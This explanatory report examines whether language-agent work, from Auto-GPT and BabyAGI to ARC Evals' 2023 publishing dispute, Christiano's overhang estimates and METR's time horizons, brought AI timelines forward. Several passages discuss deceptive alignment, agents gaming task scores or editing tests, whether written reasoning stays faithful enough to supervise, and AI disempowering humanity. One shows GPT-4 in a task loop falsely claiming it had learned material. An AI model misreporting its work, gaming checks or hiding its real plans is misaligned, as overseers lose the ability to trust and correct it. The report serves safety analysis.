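# Whether language-agent research and products shortened AI timelines

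## What it would mean for agents to shorten timelines

A language agent is a large language model that a program calls repeatedly, with tools and some memory, to pursue a goal over many steps. The model itself only takes in and produces text, and the program turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a web page or running code. Since 2023, researchers, hobbyists and companies have built language agents that search the web, operate computers and write software. Over the same years, people concerned with AI safety have argued about whether anyone who shares their concern should help build them.

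Much of that argument depends on timelines. A timeline is the date when AI reaches a stated level, such as being able to do nearly all human jobs or being beyond its developers' control. An earlier date leaves less time for safety research and lawmaking.

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue for agents about as confidently as anyone has. The agents they describe store their goals and plans as ordinary sentences, which people can read and correct. The paper starts from a 10% chance that humans lose control of AI with catastrophic results, and in two worked examples the rise of language agents cuts that to 1.9% or 0.05%. Every figure is conditional on somebody building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can form and carry out complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals.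 The calculation leaves out when AGI is built, which is what the standard objection to building agents is about.

### The objection

Customers will pay far more for an agent that does a day of a programmer's work than for a chatbot that saves them a few minutes on an email, because the alternative to the agent is a programmer's salary. That revenue, and the hope of more, attracts investors and engineers. Most of what the money buys is general-purpose. The chips that run agents for customers can also train the next model, and what engineers learn by making one product reliable applies to everything else their company builds. The next model makes a better agent, which brings in more money, and it is also a step closer to whatever level of capability is dangerous.

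The objection has force because the safety benefit is limited to agents whose plans people can read, while the extra money and talent help every design, including models that learn to do whole tasks without any readable plan. If those models win commercially, the safety benefit will be lost, but AI development will still have accelerated.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept one premise of the objection, that the safety advantages of language agents will draw investment into research on their capabilities. Their recommendation shifts somewhat over the paper. Early on, they call for prioritizing research into the capabilities of language agents. Near the end, they write that their recommendation "is not to improve agential capabilities", only that those already investing in agents should choose language agents. The second position is easier to defend because it redirects money that investors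 would spend anyway. But it assumes that total investment stays the same when one option becomes more attractive, and the objection depends on that being false.

None of this is settled by logic. Customers might not pay, or investors might have spent the same sums on chatbots.

### What the scaffold does and what the model does

The scaffold is the software that makes a model into an agent: its instructions, tools, memory and control loop. Many sources call it a harness. Suppose somebody files a bug report saying that a calendar program goes wrong when a user moves an appointment from 31 January to the following month. The scaffold sends the model the report and a description of the available tools, typically a command line and a file editor. The model replies with the text of a command to list the program's files. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and calls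 the model again. The next reply opens the file that handles dates. A few calls later, the model writes a short script that adds a month to 31 January, and the scaffold runs it. The script prints "31 February". The model writes a correction to the file, and the scaffold saves it and reruns the script, which now prints "28 February". The model then writes a test for leap years, the test passes, and the model's closing message ends the loop.

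Real agents get much the same instructions. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (Ganhotra, 2024) reproduces one agent's instructions, which are to explore the code, write a script that triggers the error, edit the code, rerun the script, and think about edge cases.

A scaffold can be very simple. Anthropic's scaffold for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had a prompt, a command-line tool and an editing tool, and left as much control as possible to the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about a benchmark of real software bugs, describes a loop in which the model takes one action at a time. Small design choices still matter. Epoch's prompt includes an instruction not to modify the tests, because without it a model might fix the bug correctly but rename a function along the way and fail the grading.

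The most common yardstick for agents is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Human experts first do the tasks against the clock. Then, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a logistic curve for each agent, which predicts the chance of success from the time the task takes a human:

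$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a human, $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% horizon, the value of $t$ at which the formula gives one half. If $\beta$ is 0.7, an agent with a two-hour horizon reaches 80% success only on tasks of about half an hour or less. Because the horizon is measured in human time, the agent may finish a two-hour task in minutes, and a two-hour horizon does not mean that it can run unattended for two hours.

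METR's paper estimated that o3, an OpenAI model then at the frontier, had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. It also found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. The horizon measures a model and its scaffold together, so a rise doesn't show which of them improved. To get a timeline from the trend, a forecaster also has to choose the horizon that would count as AGI and extend the trend to it.

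### A forecast is not a date

Agents could shorten timelines by making AGI arrive sooner or by leading people to expect it sooner. When people in this field say that their timelines have shortened, they usually mean the second. Suppose a researcher in 2022 expected AGI in 2050, watched an agent fix bugs in 2024, and now expects it in 2035. Agents may have brought AGI fifteen years closer, or it may have been due around 2035 anyway and the demonstration improved her estimate. Her new forecast is the same in both cases, so surveying a thousand such researchers would not show which had happened.

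*Technocalvinism*, by Workshop Labs co-founder Luke Drago, treats a change in forecasts as evidence that AI itself will arrive sooner. Drago argues that particular choices sped AI up: Google published the design behind modern language models, donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there did not expect it to succeed. He writes that general intelligence is decades closer as a result, and he cites a tenfold fall in expert timelines since 2020. Those choices may well have mattered, but the fall in expert timelines doesn't show that they did. Experts would have revised their estimates just as far if AI had always been going to arrive early and their earlier estimates had been wrong.

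A changed forecast can also change when AGI arrives. An investor who expects AGI in 2035 spends sooner than one who expects it in 2050, so if an agent demonstration convinced an investor to expect AGI earlier, it moved the date through that investor's spending. Measuring this effect means measuring the spending. The objection to building agents is that it makes AGI arrive sooner, and a changed forecast is evidence for that only if somebody acted on the forecast.

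### Routes forward and routes back

Agent work could shorten timelines in four ways. The most direct is to get more capability from a fixed model. A better loop or memory lets an existing model do what would otherwise require a later one. It is uncertain how long such a gain lasts, because a stronger model may not need the scaffold. In that case, the scaffold made the capability available earlier but adds nothing to the stronger model.

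Agent tasks can also be used to train models. Tests can automatically grade a bug fix, for example, and a company can use the result to change the model's weights. In this end-to-end training, the developer rewards success on the whole task instead of improving the software around a fixed model. The training usually takes place in a reinforcement learning (RL) environment, a simulated workplace with tasks and an automatic grader. This approach speeds up AI progress but weakens the safety case for language agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommend them as an alternative to agents that learn by reinforcement, but here language-agent tasks are used to train agents by reinforcement.

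Agents can also shorten timelines by raising money for computing power, both through sales and by making the companies that sell them more valuable to investors. The sales figures that companies announce are often run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so they can't be read as revenue already earned. The money increases capability only if it buys training compute, the computing power used to make new models, and that depends on how many chips factories can supply.

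The last route is faster AI research. AI developers write a great deal of code, and agents can do some of that work. Unlike a one-off scaffold improvement, this gain compounds, because the better model it produces speeds up later research. The size of the gain depends on what slows researchers down. If they mostly wait for experiments to finish on scarce chips, faster programming helps them less than the amount of code they write would suggest.

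Three effects run in the opposite direction. One is that early work uses up the easy gains. An overhang is capability that existing models already have but nobody has yet drawn out, so a small investment could release it quickly. Working on agents while models are weak draws the overhang down gradually, leaving less for a sudden jump when models are strong. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed in 2023 that, through this effect, each day of acceleration from agents would be offset by half a day of slowdown later. Early work could also add to later speed, if years of practice with agents made people quicker at getting the most out of each new model.

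Running agents for customers also uses chips that could otherwise train new models, as long as the supply of chips is fixed. Over a few years the effect probably reverses, because customers' payments finance new data centres. A product could therefore slow training in its first year and speed it up by its third, in which case a study covering only the first year would wrongly conclude that the product's lasting effect was to slow training.

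Agents could also delay AI development by doing visible damage. Unlike a chatbot that only writes text, an agent can delete files or break into a computer system, and such an incident may lead a company to pause or a legislature to act. The resulting delay offsets the acceleration from agents only if it would not have happened without them and if it lasts. A company that pauses for a month and then catches up has hardly changed when advanced AI arrives.

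### Who else was about to do it

The counterfactual effect of a paper or product is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Estimating it requires knowing who else would have done the same work and how soon, and whether the model or the scaffold was the limiting factor.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the strongest general argument that the effect is small. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that agents able to replace human workers are coming whatever anyone chooses, and that the only choice is whether to hasten them or wait for others to do so. The three have an interest in the question, since they founded Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training agents, and the essay ends with a job advertisement. As evidence, they cite simultaneous inventions. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult both found the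 same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in April. For language models, they estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

Kevin Kelly (2010), a writer on technology, cites the psychologist Dean Simonton's finding that more eminent scientists took part in more simultaneous discoveries. Lord Kelvin took part in thirty. Kelly's explanation is that the most consequential next steps attract the most people. If the same is true of agents, the ideas with the largest effects would often be the ones where any single inventor made the least difference, because many others were already working on them.

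Drago responds with examples of inventions that were not promptly developed further. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. These cases weaken the claim that history could have unfolded in only one order. They are less relevant to agents, because many well-funded groups could see the potential rewards and each other's results.

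A more serious difficulty for Barnett and colleagues is that inevitability and acceleration are compatible. They grant that people can hasten or delay inevitable developments, and the objection is only that agent work hastened them by months or years. That can be true even if agents were certain to arrive eventually. Drago makes a related point about their recruiting, that people who truly thought the outcome inevitable would not need to work for it. Simultaneous invention does put a rough ceiling on how much an inventor sped up the invention itself. If a rival is a month behind, the inventor has brought it forward by about a month.

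The effect on the date of AGI is usually smaller still. Suppose a memory technique makes agents markedly better, and a rival would have found it six months later. If AGI is years away, everyone will have the technique by then either way, so it has no direct effect on the date. Having it six months early can still matter indirectly, for example through earlier chip orders or faster research. If the technique made all AI research 10% faster during those six months, which is a generous assumption, six months of work would take about five and a half, and AGI would arrive a little over two weeks earlier.

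The limiting factor matters because a scaffold built before models are good enough to use it has little effect. The useful product appears when a good enough model does, more or less regardless of who wrote the scaffold or when. Many people suspected this was true of Auto-GPT, an open-source agent that became famous in 2023 before it worked well. Testing changes to the model and the scaffold separately can show which one is limiting performance. If a new model does far better in an old scaffold, and a new scaffold hardly helps an old model, the model was the constraint. Anthropic reports that open-source developers and startups have greatly improved results with the same model by changing the scaffold, so the scaffold is sometimes the constraint, at least on benchmarks, where developers can tune it to the kind of task it will face.

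The answer also depends on whose work is in question. Suppose five companies are each about three months from releasing a good coding agent. Removing any one of them would delay the first good agent by a few weeks at most, while removing all five could delay it by years. Each company could then truthfully say that its own product made almost no difference, even though coding agents as a whole made a large one. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit makes a similar objection to the Mechanize essay, which he says leaves no room for the possibility that humanity, though not very coordinated now, might become more so and deliberately choose its path through technology. The effect of a single company is what matters to an engineer deciding whether to take a job, while a government considering a rule for all five needs to know their combined effect.

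## The 2023 dispute over publishing what was known about agents

In July 2023 ARC Evals, the research group that later became METR, had to decide how much to publish about the language agents it was testing. The group wanted to know whether models such as GPT-4 and Claude could do dangerous things when run as agents. A fair test needs a competent agent, so the findings were bound to include some hints on building one. Publishing them could help legislators judge the risk, but also help startups improve their products.

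In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued for publishing. He had helped start the group and wrote at its request, but spoke only for himself. He wanted it to share its tasks, its results, its view of what agents did well and badly, and even small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results. Around 1 August the group released a description of its tests on GPT-4 and Claude, but left out the transcripts, the details of the agents and any close discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano thought the group should eventually be considerably more open.

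He knew that this was controversial, particularly among effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI, but he believed that most safety researchers agreed with him. He complained that nobody had set out the case against sharing in any detail.

### The case for publishing

Part of the argument was about the design of agents like Auto-GPT, which split a goal into steps that a person can read. At each step, the model does roughly what it predicts a sensible human would approve of. Nobody has to write a numerical score for the whole task, so the agent has no score to game. Christiano also expected good scaffolds to reach any given level of performance with a smaller model. He thought the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while it pursues other aims, grew with the complexity of the model that developers train end to end, so using a smaller model would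 reduce it.

The comparison is between equally capable systems. If two systems can both do a week of programming, he would rather have the one with the smaller model and the more elaborate scaffold. This doesn't show that improving scaffolds is safe, because a better scaffold on the same model makes the system more capable. To show that this extra capability might do little harm, he needed an argument about timing.

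That argument concerned an overhang of easy improvements to agents that nobody had yet made. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. Christiano thought the overhang would be massive if they were spending only millions on making agents out of those models and if agent design mattered much to performance. He compared it to dry tinder. Once agents looked profitable, investment would increase and researchers would rush to make whatever easy improvements remained.

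He applied the same reasoning, less strongly, to chips. If AI companies buy every available chip today, they can train bigger models next year, but the next increase has to wait until the manufacturer TSMC makes more chips, and the one after that until it builds new factories. He even guessed that the world would be safer if somebody had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with more researchers and a larger number of worse computers, because further scaling would then have been too expensive. By 2023 he no longer thought general acceleration was beneficial and expected it to do harm on balance, though less than most of his readers feared.

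Christiano's main reason for publishing was that developers who underestimate a model skimp on security, and governments respond largely to what AI can visibly do. The people pushing AI forward fastest already knew the models well from working with them, so published findings would mostly inform everyone else. Those people were also already running short of chips, money and trained staff, which limited how much extra enthusiasm could speed them up. Christiano thought that realistic gains in understanding could cut the risk from AI by tens of percent. His self-described wild guess was that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harm from acceleration. At that ratio, if the benefits cut risk by 20%, acceleration would add back 2 to 4%.

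Someone can accept the argument about understanding without believing that agents are safe. One commenter was much less sure than Christiano that speeding up agents was harmless, but still thought that argument justified publishing most test results. Christiano agreed that either argument was enough by itself, and that the one about understanding was probably more important.

### One day now for half a day later

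For agents in particular, Christiano put numbers on the trade. Half a day returned for each day of acceleration was his central guess, and he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He also guessed that an extra day once AI systems are very powerful is worth about twice an extra day now. Let $r$ be the number of days returned and $v$ the value of a later day, measured in present days. The trade gives up one present day and gets back $r$ later ones, so its net value is

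$$rv - 1$$

With his central guesses, this is $0.5 \times 2 - 1 = 0$, so the trade breaks even. The results across his range, with $v$ held at 2, are as follows.

| Days returned later ($r$) | Net value, in present days | How much sooner advanced AI arrives | Value of a later day needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 1 day | none is enough |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 days | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 days | 2 |
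| 0.9 | +0.8 | 0.1 days | 1.1 |

Throughout that range, agent work still makes advanced AI arrive sooner, so Christiano accepted the factual part of the standard objection. He disputed how much harm this does, arguing that the time is lost from a period when safety researchers have only weak systems to study, and that some of it is regained when they have strong ones.

The estimate of $r$ depends on how neglected agents were. If every kind of AI progress moved forward by a day, advanced AI would arrive exactly a day sooner, so the average $r$ across all kinds of work must be zero. Neglected areas have an $r$ above zero because later investors would have covered the same ground quickly. Heavily funded areas have an $r$ below zero, which means that a day of acceleration there eventually becomes more than a day. He placed software above zero and computing hardware well below. If agents really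 were neglected, their $r$ is also above zero, but the figure of 0.5 is a guess. Measuring it would require knowing how much a scaffold adds to a fixed model, and the tests of coding agents described later in the report give some idea of that.

Another commenter thought practice might cancel the effect, because people who spend years building agents on weak models will be quicker at building them on strong ones. If a day gained now leads to a further half day gained later, $r$ is −0.5 and the trade loses the equivalent of two present days. Christiano had heard versions of this argument. He thought that analysis on paper and the previous ten years of AI both pointed the other way, though he conceded that the issue wasn't completely straightforward.

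The value of a later day depends on how people will behave. He expected technical work on AI risk to increase radically as systems became dangerous, since researchers could then produce failures in the laboratory and study systems close to the ones they feared. For policy, he thought an extra day in 2023 was worth far more than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected that value to double several more times. If $v$ reached 4, a return of a quarter of a day would break even. The policy reactions to the agent incidents of 2026 are a partial test of his expectations.

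Christiano noted one objection himself, that most of the useful policy work might come from altruists whose numbers wouldn't grow much as the danger grew. He didn't find this plausible, because the quantity and quality of such work had already risen. A commenter raised a more basic objection, that the returned half day is worth something only if people live to use it. Christiano's trade assumes that the next large jump in capability won't be catastrophic, and the commenter wasn't willing to assume that.

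Given such rough inputs, Christiano was ambivalent about improving agents. He tentatively guessed that this was good on balance, but he was hesitant about deliberately speeding up their development for safety's sake. He strongly discouraged anyone from taking that up as a project, because researchers with commercial motives would be looking for the same improvements anyway. His position therefore doesn't support joining an agent startup to make AI safer.

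### Whether agents would stay readable

The strongest objection to the safety argument came from a commenter called habryka. He thought that sharing information was probably still good, but he rejected the idea that better language agents were good for safety, because he didn't expect them to keep working in readable steps. He wrote that Auto-GPT did not work, and that he knew of no fair test in which splitting a task between separate model calls beat writing a good prompt. He expected developers to train models on complicated, game-like environments until the models did their long-term planning internally. The result would still be a language agent, but nobody could check its plans by reading them. He considered this one of the worst ways AI could develop for anyone trying to align it.

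Christiano answered that he had meant better scaffolds, and he revised the post to say so. He thought knowledge about scaffolds would barely help a company that trained its agents end to end. That is a good answer for advice on prompts and memory, but it is less convincing for the tasks and evaluation frameworks he also wanted to share. A company can turn a well-made public test suite into an RL environment, or copy its design to build more environments. If Habryka was right about where agents were heading, the tests were the publication most likely to speed up agent development.

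Habryka suggested a bet, and Christiano offered predictions. Several of these concern chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

- The gap between a model's immediate answer and what it can do with chain of thought, tools and decomposition would continue to grow.
- There was a 50% chance that splitting a task among separate calls, with context hidden between them, would obviously improve performance by about as much as chain of thought does.
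- Models trained end to end on task performance would continue to reason in steps that at least looked comprehensible, and would continue to use tools through human interfaces.
- End-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to how well agents worked, probably smaller than the difference made by training on human ratings.

Habryka expected end-to-end training to make a big difference. He also thought that as models improved, their written reasoning would become a poorer guide to how they reached their answers.

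Christiano's last prediction now looks wrong, since developers did turn to training on whole tasks, as a later section describes. His prediction before that, about comprehensible steps, matters more for safety. If a model trained end to end still writes its plans in English and acts on them, people can supervise it in much the way Christiano wanted. Habryka could then be right about how companies build agents but wrong about how hard the agents are to oversee. However, Christiano predicted only that the steps would be "superficially" comprehensible, and a supervisor needs the written steps to be the ones the model actually follows.

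Neither man had much evidence in 2023. The best example in the discussion was Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by reading a text description of the game and writing code to control it. The commenter who cited it noted that tests with parts of the scaffold removed had shown that those parts mattered. He or she granted that end-to-end training could produce a better player, but argued that training is expensive, so for many tasks somebody would build a passable scaffold before anybody trained a model.

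Habryka wondered how much of this came from who had access to the model. Outsiders couldn't retrain it, so they built elaborate software around it, whereas OpenAI would probably train the model and need only a light scaffold. If he was right, the overhang was large for hobbyists but much smaller for the frontier companies, on which timelines mainly depend.

### The claim of a tenfold cut in risk

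Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini relied on readable plans even more than Christiano did. They concluded that the rise of language agents should lower estimates of the probability of catastrophe by about one order of magnitude. Their starting figure of 10% is the product of four probabilities assigned by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, each conditional on AGI and on the earlier claims being true: that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems end up seeking power (0.65), that they permanently disempower humanity (0.4), and that this amounts to an existential catastrophe (0.95).

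They judge that language agents reduce the first and third of these numbers "very substantially" and the second "moderately". If those words mean tenfold and twofold reductions respectively, the result is their figure of 0.05%, which makes catastrophe about 200 times less likely. If they mean cuts of a half and a quarter, the result is 1.9%, which makes it about five times less likely. The order of magnitude is a round figure between these two reductions.

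If agents bring AGI forward and leave less time to prepare, one of the four probabilities should rise, most naturally the first, but the paper doesn't adjust for this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could answer that the adjustment would make little difference. In their more cautious example, losing a few months would have to multiply the risk more than fivefold to cancel the benefit, which is a lot for so short a time.

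That answer works only if the benefit is real, and their estimate of the benefit rests partly on a judgement that language agents will be widely used. They expected this because language agents were more capable than rival designs and easier to use, and because customers and governments prefer systems they can understand. A commenter on the forum version of the paper expected developers to train separate models specifically to act as agents. Kirk-Giannini replied that the existence of less safe designs did not undermine an argument about the safety of language agents. The commenter answered that the other designs would probably turn out more useful or more profitable. Kirk-Giannini's reply is a fair defence of the design, but the tenfold figure also depends on which design is widely adopted. The paper concedes that if language agents underperform agents trained by reinforcement learning,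 investors will have reason to switch to the reinforcement-trained agents.

Another of their premises is outdated. They argued that the model inside an agent would find it very hard to pursue its own aims, partly because nobody tells it that its outputs drive actions. Current scaffolds begin by describing the available tools to the model. The same commenter had expected something like this in 2023, suggesting that developers might put some background in the prompts of models trained for agent work.

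### What people would have tried anyway

One commenter replied to Christiano that the most important question was whether somebody else would soon have done the same thing. The example was ChaosGPT, a copy of Auto-GPT that a prankster had instructed to destroy humanity. If people were about to build it anyway, the commenter argued, testers could learn something with almost no downside by first trying something similar under controlled conditions. The commenter thought it was probably a bad idea for testers to build a better version than any user would have attempted, or to build it much sooner, but admitted that nobody knows in advance which experiments others will try.

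Christiano's formula gives the value of each day of acceleration but not the number of days, which his evidence suggests was small. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered chain of thought, and staff at OpenAI had discussed it before they trained the model. According to Christiano, it didn't spread at first because few people had access to GPT-3 and it did not yet work very well. He saw the same pattern in Auto-GPT and in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. Several people had developed similar tools independently, and the tools caught on before they really worked. If publishing an agent design brings it forward by only a week, the gain or loss is small whatever the value of each day.

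Publishing scores can also speed up development by giving companies something to compete over. One commenter worried that laboratories would chase the best result on ARC's tests to prove that their model was the most capable, and suggested that the group report only the best performance on each task across all models. Someone who was apparently a member of the group replied that it had so far published only the number of agents that completed each task, which also made models hard to compare. That protection didn't last, since METR now publishes time horizons for models by name. Christiano's point about repeated discovery doesn't resolve this worry, because even if every laboratory already knows how to build a good agent, a public ranking may lead them to put more effort into it.

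Seth Herd's experience is some evidence that staying quiet did not prevent language agents from being built. Herd, who had spent some 20 years studying how the brain directs its own thinking, had seen that software around a language model might supply the goals and memory it lacked. He limited what he said about the idea to avoid helping anyone build it, but other people built it in the spring of 2023. The first version of BabyAGI, an agent that works through a list of tasks it writes for itself, took about three days to build, and GPT-4 wrote all the code. In *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023), Herd concluded that the idea was no longer secret. He also thought that by not discussing it, he had failed to think through what it meant for alignment.

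Herd was certain that agents would accelerate timelines. Improving a scaffold takes little computing power, so individuals and small companies could contribute, and he expected each added ability to make the others more useful. For instance, an agent that can recall how it ordered something from one website can plan better when it orders from another. He did not allow for an overhang that would return some of the lost time later. He welcomed agents because they reason in English, which he thought might be worth more than the time lost. In the slightly earlier *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), he had called easily built agents "terrible news for capabilities" and expected an internet full of them within a year.

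Herd later reviewed that forecast, after OpenAI's o1 and other models trained to reason had appeared. He wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than he expected, for two main reasons. Models were worse at step-by-step reasoning than he had assumed, and fixing that took specialized training. They also struggled to understand web pages until they could view them as images. He added that developers had been more enthusiastic about better models, and less about better agents, than he had predicted. His case for agents had also changed. He now thought their biggest advantage was that developers train language models to follow instructions as intended, a tendency that a scaffold can strengthen but does not create.

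This is one participant's explanation, but it bears on ARC Evals' decision. Both obstacles Herd named were weaknesses of the models, which publishing a better prompt or memory system could not have fixed in 2023. Design tips from the group's tests would therefore have sped up the arrival of capable agents very little. The same weaknesses also undercut the hope of using up the overhang early, because a better scaffold could not get much more out of models that reasoned this poorly.

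## Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and later open-source agents

A few months before ARC Evals made its decision, hobbyists ran a large, disorderly test of how much GPT-4 could do with a scaffold. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023. Two weeks later Yohei Nakajima, a partner at an early-stage venture capital firm in Seattle, described on Twitter a program that set its own tasks. A friend named it BabyAGI. On 30 March Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a software company in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT to GitHub. Neither man worked at an AI laboratory. Kahn (2023) reports in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Nakajima had noticed people asking ChatGPT to act as a startup's co-founder, and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. He was surprised when other developers started using his code.

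### How the two programs worked

BabyAGI's documentation describes a short loop. The user supplies an objective, such as planning a week of meals, and a first task. The script sends both to the model, along with any relevant earlier results, and saves the answer in a database that can look up text by its meaning. It then sends a second prompt, containing the objective, the latest result and the current task list, to generate new tasks, such as choosing seven dinners and writing a shopping list. It uses a third prompt to have the model put the list in order. The script repeats the loop with the task at the top of the list until somebody stops it. One published version had 140 lines, 105 of them code.

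Nakajima's original BabyAGI wrote about tasks without carrying them out. *BabyAGI*, a guide from the makers of the LangChain toolkit, warns that without tools the program produces a good list of tasks but no concrete results. In *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer gave a homemade version of BabyAGI the objective of becoming a machine learning expert, starting with learning about tensors, the arrays of numbers that machine learning programs work on. GPT-4 replied, "I have already learned about tensors", and offered an overview. A loop of this kind treats whatever the model writes as the result of the task and moves on to the next one.

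Richards gave Auto-GPT the means to act: internet access, short-term and long-term memory, and the ability to write and run code. In VentureBeat's example of preparing a podcast, the program could research the subject online and then, unprompted, draw up a list of topics and titles. Richards presented Auto-GPT (2023) as an experimental showcase for GPT-4, and it quickly became famous. GitHub users bookmark projects by giving them stars. Changelog Nightly's *Auto-GPT, MochiDiffusion, LMFlow, GPTeacher, ChatGPT-Plugins-Collection and more!* (2023) listed Auto-GPT with 2,104 stars on 2 April, 1,509 of them added in a day. Tech Garden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023) listed 59,090 by 14 April, and Tech Garden's figure for the next day was 67,717. Auto-GPT passed 100,000 on 21 April, as the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital noted, which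 gave it more stars than Kubernetes, software that much of the internet runs on.

Starring a repository takes one click, so stars are weak evidence of use. AgentGPT, a version that ran in a web browser, had over 280,000 users nine days after its launch, which is better evidence of interest. But most people had given up on both Auto-GPT and BabyAGI by the end of 2023, according to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025). Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI* shows that Nakajima archived his original in September 2024. Auto-GPT is still under development as a different sort of product. It gained 826 stars over two months in late 2026, according to Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* (2026), compared with ten times as many in a single day in April 2023.

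### Why they failed

GPT-4 could usually write a sensible list of tasks and sometimes complete a few of them, but it had trouble working through the list. One early reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept rewriting its first task instead of going on to the second. Sequoia Capital's staff built some agents and found that the agents got stuck repeating a task or got stuck on a step they had invented.

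Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing $n$ steps is

$$P = p^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time.

| Success on each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
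|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 44% | 4% | almost never |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The table's first row comes from Daniel Jeffries, formerly of Stability AI, who told VentureBeat that Auto-GPT failed "15-30% of the time in reasoning". He didn't say how he had measured this or whether he meant each step. If he did mean each step, an agent would almost always fail a 20-step task, even at the 15% rate. The table also shows why agents can seem to become useful all at once. Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% barely changes how a chatbot feels to use, since most people ask it for one thing at a time, but it lets an agent handle tasks about five times as long with the same overall success rate.

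The formula treats every step as equally risky, but the agents of 2023 were more likely to make a mistake after they had already made one. Understanding AI compares them with a neural network that the computer scientist Stephane Ross trained around 2009 to play a kart-racing game by copying him. Ross drove well, so the training data contained few examples of a kart near the edge of the track. Once the network's kart drifted a little, it was in a situation the training data covered less well, so the network made a bigger mistake and eventually drove off. GPT-4 had learned mainly by imitating text, which contained few examples of an agent recovering from its own mistake 40 steps earlier. Microsoft's Bing chatbot seems to have had the same weakness. It became erratic in long conversations, so Microsoft limited chats to five rounds, but an agent with that limit wouldn't be useful.

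In another respect, the formula is too harsh, because an agent can notice and correct its mistakes. If it repairs a share $c$ of its errors, the failure rate per step is $(1-p)(1-c)$. With $p$ at 95% and $c$ at 80%, that rate is 1%, the same as if the model made a fifth as many errors and repaired none. This is an argument for improving the agent loop, and plenty of people made it at the time. *On AutoGPT*, an essay written during the wave, predicted rapid improvement and said it would be easy to fix agents getting stuck in loops.

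To catch a mistake, an agent needs something to check its work against. An agent fixing a bug can run the program's tests, but one trying to build a Twitter following has little to use except the output of the same model that made the mistake. A few lines of code can stop an agent from repeating itself, but they can't determine what it should do instead. For open-ended tasks, $c$ therefore depended on the model nearly as much as $p$ did, and the people writing agent loops could do little to improve either.

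Eric Simons, who runs the software company StackBlitz, says his company tried in early 2024 to build a product that would make a working app from a single request, but the models could not write accurate enough code. When new models appeared in the middle of that year, his developers tested them and decided they could now build the product, which became Bolt.new. This is one executive's recollection, but it suggests that the product depended on better models even in coding, where results are easy to check and a good loop ought to help most.

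The number of people who tried is further evidence against a large overhang in 2023. More than 800 people have contributed code to Auto-GPT, and many others built their own versions. If a modest improvement to the loop could have made GPT-4 reliable at general errands, one of them would probably have found it. Most were amateurs working in their spare time, though, so a well-funded team might have done better.

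### Who else was building agents

Almost every part of Auto-GPT had appeared in earlier work. In December 2021 OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to answer questions by searching the web, following links and collecting quotations in a text-only browser. In September 2022 the startup Adept demonstrated ACT-1, a model that carried out typed requests by clicking and typing in ordinary web software. A month later, researchers at Princeton and Google described ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between writing down its reasoning and taking an action, such as looking something up in Wikipedia, and reads the result before reasoning further. Most language agents still use a recognisable version of this loop. On 23 March 2023, a week before Richards uploaded Auto-GPT, OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web, run code and use other companies' services.

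Richards combined these pieces with a new model, removed the need for a person to approve each step, and gave the result away. That was enough to make it popular, but it was not much of a technical lead. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* called the path to such agents obvious in retrospect, and *On AutoGPT* noted that some people were already claiming to have seen it coming. Claims made in hindsight are weaker evidence than the timing. Two people on different continents, neither an AI researcher, produced similar programs within days of each other, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. The three developers of AgentGPT had also been building agents in their spare time, for use inside companies, before they had heard of either program. All this fits Christiano's observation that several people had developed such tools independently.

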